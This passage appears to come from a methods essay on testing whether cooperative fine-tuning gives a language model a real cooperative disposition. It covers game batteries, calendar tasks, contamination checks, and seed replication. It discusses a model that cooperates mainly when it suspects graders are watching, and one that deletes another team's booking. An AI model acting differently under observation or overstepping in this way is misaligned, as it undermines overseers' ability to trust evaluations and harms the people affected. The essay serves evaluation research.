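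In the cooperative version of the client email, the assistant credits Priya and asks whether she has agreed to release her figures. In the competitive version, it writes an equally warm email but presents the figures as the user's own, and asks only whether the client would prefer a chart. In the neutral version, the user worked out the figures alone, and the assistant asks the same question about the chart. The assistant asks a question in all three versions because, if only the cooperative one asked questions, models trained on it might leave the other team's booking alone simply from having learned to pause before acting.

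One model should write all three versions from a shared outline. Kumar and colleagues produced their matched documents this way, and the documents in their four sets averaged between 863 and 896 words. To check the tone, the company could have a classifier read only the opening sentence of each reply and guess which set it came from. If it is right much more than a third of the time, the sets don't match in tone.

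If the cooperative copies behave more cooperatively than the parent, the parent's own habits can't explain the difference, but fine-tuning in general could. If they also behave more cooperatively than the neutral copies, that rules out fine-tuning in general, as well as tone, length and the influence of the model that wrote the replies. But the neutral conversations never mention a conflict between people, so the cooperative copies may only have learned to notice such conflicts. The competitive copies can test this because they were trained on the same conflicts. If they also spare more bookings than the neutral copies, noticing conflicts is the better explanation, but if they spare fewer, the assistant's choices in the training conversations made the difference.

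A company that uses RL also needs a control arm in which the grader rewards general helpfulness on the same conversations. Whether or not it uses RL, it should leave calendars and shared rooms out of all the training data. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly removed all health and science conversations from their training on beneficial traits. The model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, which is much better evidence of transfer than the same improvement would have been if the training had included those conversations. The company should use the competitive copies only for testing and never release them to customers.

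### The tests and their order

The company runs the cheapest tests first.

| Test | Main measure | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations | Share of agreements kept in chat | None |
| Single-round games in which the partner has already cooperated | Share of games in which the model cooperates | None |
| Payoff sweep | Stopping price | None |
| Repeated games with a long history | Cooperation in a known last round with a partner who has just cooperated | None |
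| Calendar tasks with tools | Share of runs that leave the booking alone | None, but someone has to build the tasks |
| Contrastive beliefs about graders | Gap between two copies with opposite beliefs | Two more copies of each model tested |
| Opposing training | Persistence ratio | Several more copies of each model tested |

If the cooperative copies don't beat the neutral ones even in new conversations, the training has failed and the company can stop. A tie in the games is no reason to stop, because the calendar tasks are closer to the training conversations and the cooperative copies may still do better on them.

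The company should choose the measures before it sees any results. If the training had no effect and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. Choosing the best of several measures for each test would raise that chance further. One way to correct for multiple tests is Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest of the seven p-values with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison between models.

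The written plan should also specify how many copies the company will train and how it will count answers that don't name a move. Bin Tareaf (2026) had 12 open models play economic games for *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, and publicly deposited a plan about three hours before the first run. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) trained models under four conditions with eight random seeds each, and fixed its comparisons before any confirmatory runs existed.

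Before the study, the company should run a pilot on the parent alone, adjusting the instructions and payoffs until the parent cooperates in roughly half of the games, and then keep them fixed. If every arm defects in nearly every game, as the models of Tewolde and colleagues did in single rounds, the game can't distinguish between them.

Each game should list its two actions in each order equally often. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points, although every word and payoff stayed the same. Most games should also use neutral labels. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma in two wordings with identical payoffs. One offers "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. A model with a considerate style might avoid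 the exploitative option merely because of how it sounds.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A model can also do well in a famous game by reproducing what people have written about it. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to a study in which groups of models seemed to develop shared conventions spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked whether these resembled any theory in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, so the groups might only have been reproducing published findings. The parent's training data surely contains even more about the prisoner's dilemma.

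The company can't remove that text from the parent's pretraining. But every arm starts from the same parent, so that text alone can't give the cooperative copies an advantage over the neutral ones. A leak into the company's own conversations would be worse because it could affect only one arm.

Searching for exact matches is the easiest check. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open models, looked for short sequences shared by training documents and test items, and acknowledges that this misses paraphrases and translations. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tried standard filters on training items that restated a test item in different words, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

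A better method first shortlists the conversations closest in meaning to each test scenario, then has a model judge whether they are duplicates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used this kind of process to remove 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. If the company has 300 test scenarios and shortlists 100 conversations for each, the model has to judge 30,000 pairs instead of 3 million.

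Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. By that standard, a conversation about crediting Priya is acceptable, but one about a double-booked projector duplicates the meeting room task. But removing only the duplicates of particular tests may not be enough. When the team trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a reasoning benchmark, accuracy on the other half also rose by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy didn't rise on a related benchmark, although the model scored close to chance there. So the company should remove every conversation about competing for a shared resource, even if it matches no particular test.

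Researchers should also write the test games after the model's training has finished. A program can draw new payoffs that satisfy the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma and combine them with an unfamiliar story and new action names. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game will stop a model from recognising it, so some games should have payoffs that make the well-known answer wrong.

Bin Tareaf included a ten-round game in which cooperating earned more in every round, including the last, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. Players in the published experiments often defect at the end, so the model was probably following a remembered pattern. If the company's copies did the same, their last-round scores would be poor evidence of what motivates them. Asking a model to name the game is an easy additional check,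 but in Bin Tareaf's study the answers didn't predict how the models played.

The company could check for a leak after training with CoDeC, a method introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025). CoDeC shows the model other examples from the same dataset and measures how they affect its confidence. The examples tend to raise confidence on unfamiliar material, but they raise it less, or even lower it, when the model has already learned the dataset. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), a score above 80% is strong evidence of contamination and one below 60% suggests there was none.

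A clean result may only mean that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a check has an 80% chance of detecting:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of test items and $e$ is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, measured in standard deviations. If $e$ is 0.5 and there are 100 games, the result is about 50%, so the check could easily miss a leak of a third of the games. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small checks, so this is only a rough guide. To measure $e$, the company could train a spare copy of the model on some of the games. It should run the check before any RL, because *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that RL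 makes leaks from earlier SFT harder to detect.

### How many games and how many models

Suppose the neutral copies cooperate in 50% of games and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. If the games are independent, the number needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

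Games that share a story aren't independent, because a model that cooperates in one is likely to cooperate in the others. With $m$ games per story and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the company has to multiply the number of games by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 11 games per story and a correlation of 0.1, it needs twice as many games. The effect can be much larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared tests of 100 maths problems and found that the standard deviation of a model's score from one test to another was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates.

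Even 10,000 independent games can't show that the training method works if one trained model played them all. They would only show that this model differs from another, and the difference might have come from the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. Counting the games as separate evidence about the method is called pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

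Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*) spent several weeks trying to improve their data for teaching models to reason in Greek before they discovered how much the random seed can matter. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

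Copies that look identical on familiar material can also differ widely elsewhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech recognition model had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on the kind of recordings used in training, but the rates varied by 8.57 points on another collection. The company's copies might be equally considerate in chat but cooperate at very different rates in games.

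The company therefore has to train several copies in each arm. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true cooperation rate between copies, $n$ the number of independent games each copy plays, $p$ the typical cooperation rate and $\Delta$ the difference to detect. The number of copies per arm is roughly

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\sigma^2 + \dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

With 400 games per copy, a $\sigma$ of 5 percentage points and a difference of 10 points, the formula gives five copies. A t-test needs six because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few models. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, the formula gives 17 copies. Playing 4,000 games with each copy instead of 400 lowers this only to 16. Smaller differences take many more training runs to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that with a $\sigma$ of 5 points, a difference of 2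 points requires about 99 runs per arm.

The company should calculate the percentage of games in which each copy cooperates, then compare those percentages. Suppose the six cooperative copies cooperate in 71%, 64%, 58%, 69%, 47% and 66% of games, and the six neutral copies in 52%, 49%, 55%, 46%, 51% and 50%. The averages are 62.5% and 50.5%, a difference of 12 points. If the company treated all 4,800 games as independent, it would report a 95% interval from about 9 to 15 points. Treating each copy as one observation gives an interval from about 3 to 21. If the company had trained only the fifth cooperative copy, which cooperated in 47% of games, it would have concluded that the method didn't work.

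If the company cares only about the copy it plans to release, games played by that copy are the right evidence. It also needs games played by the other copies if it wants to claim that its training conversations make models cooperative, or to expect the same result when it retrains next year.

### Matching results to explanations

The table compares the cooperative copies with the neutral ones and shows how well each result fits the four explanations.

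| Result | Style only | Context-bound habit | Strategic cooperation | Cooperative disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate in chat, but no lead in any game or calendar task | Expected | Possible if no task looked familiar | Possible if cooperating never paid | Unlikely |
| Ahead in office stories, level in points tables | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely | Possible if the points tables confused the model |
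| Ahead until the last round, then level, even with cooperative partners | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely |
| Large gap between copies with opposite beliefs about graders | Possible if the neutral copies have the same gap | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely |
| Ahead in unfamiliar tasks where cooperating is costly and nobody seems to be checking | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

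The company should fill in the table separately for each copy. If four copies show the last pattern and two show the first, the average would suggest a weak disposition that none of the six has. From the separate results, the company would know that its method sometimes works and that it has to test every model before release.

### Why similar tests add little

How much a result should change the company's mind depends on what it has already seen. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 40% for style, 30% for habit, and 15% each for strategic cooperation and disposition. The cooperative copies then beat the neutral ones in a single-round game presented as a points table. Next, the company can run either a second points-table game or a calendar task that looks like ordinary work and gives no sign that anyone is checking. These are invented probabilities that the cooperative copies would beat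 the neutral ones in each test under each of the four explanations.

| | First game | Second game, given the first result | Calendar task, given the first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Style only** | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| **Context-bound habit** | 15% | 80% | 30% |
| **Strategic cooperation** | 50% | 95% | 15% |
| **Cooperative disposition** | 80% | 95% | 80% |

Strategic cooperation gets 50% in the first game because the model may recognise a test and expect graders to reward cooperation. If it recognised the first game as a test, it will almost certainly recognise the second as one too.

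For a disposition, the prior times the likelihood is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The same products for all four explanations sum to 0.26. By Bayes' rule, the first game therefore raises the probability of a disposition from 15% to 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 46%.

| | Before testing | After the first game | After both games | After the first game and the calendar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style only** | 40% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
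| **Context-bound habit** | 30% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| **Strategic cooperation** | 15% | 29% | 31% | 9% |
| **Cooperative disposition** | 15% | 46% | 49% | 78% |

The second game raises the probability of a disposition by only three percentage points, and it also makes strategic cooperation slightly more likely. If the company had wrongly treated the games as independent and used the first column twice, it would have put the probability of a disposition at 68%. The calendar task is much more informative because a strategic model that passed the first game would probably fail it.

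### Objections to the study

Six copies in each of three trained arms require 18 fine-tuning runs, and the last two tests require more. A small company that can't afford this could train only three copies per arm, but with the same spread and 400 games each, it could then reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. It would do better to first drop the competitive arm and run the last two tests on only one or two typical copies.

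Running the games takes little compute. Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card, though with fairly small models. The company could use a small model to find mistakes in its prompts and scoring, but using one to draw the final conclusion would be risky. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models can't show by themselves whether an effect carries over to larger ones.

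A capable model could also recognise the entire battery as a test, and extra copies and new games don't solve this. But the company can have people rate how much each task looks like a test, then check whether the cooperative copies' lead shrinks as the tasks look more real. A lead of 15 points in obvious tests and 14 in ordinary-looking calendar work would be reassuring, while a fall from 15 to 2 would suggest that the copies cooperate mainly when they think they are being tested. If a model treated even the most realistic tasks as tests, this comparison would fail too. The contrastive documents would still offer some evidence, but the company could no longer rely on good behaviour in the battery to predict conduct at work.

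The company wants to predict how the model will behave with customers, but releasing it and comparing it with last year's model wouldn't show what effect the conversations had. König and colleagues warn that newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, and the company's customers and software will have changed too. A fairer comparison would randomly assign customers to a cooperative or a neutral copy, once both had passed basic safety checks.

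Even that comparison would be slow if failures were rare. Suppose the neutral copy wrongly deletes a booking in one of every 1,000 calendar tasks and the cooperative copy in one of every 2,000. By the same formula that gave 385 games, the company would need about 47,000 independent tasks per arm to detect the difference, and real people would lose their rooms while it collected the data. In a test, the company can give the copies a stronger incentive to delete bookings and learn much sooner, without deleting anyone's real booking.
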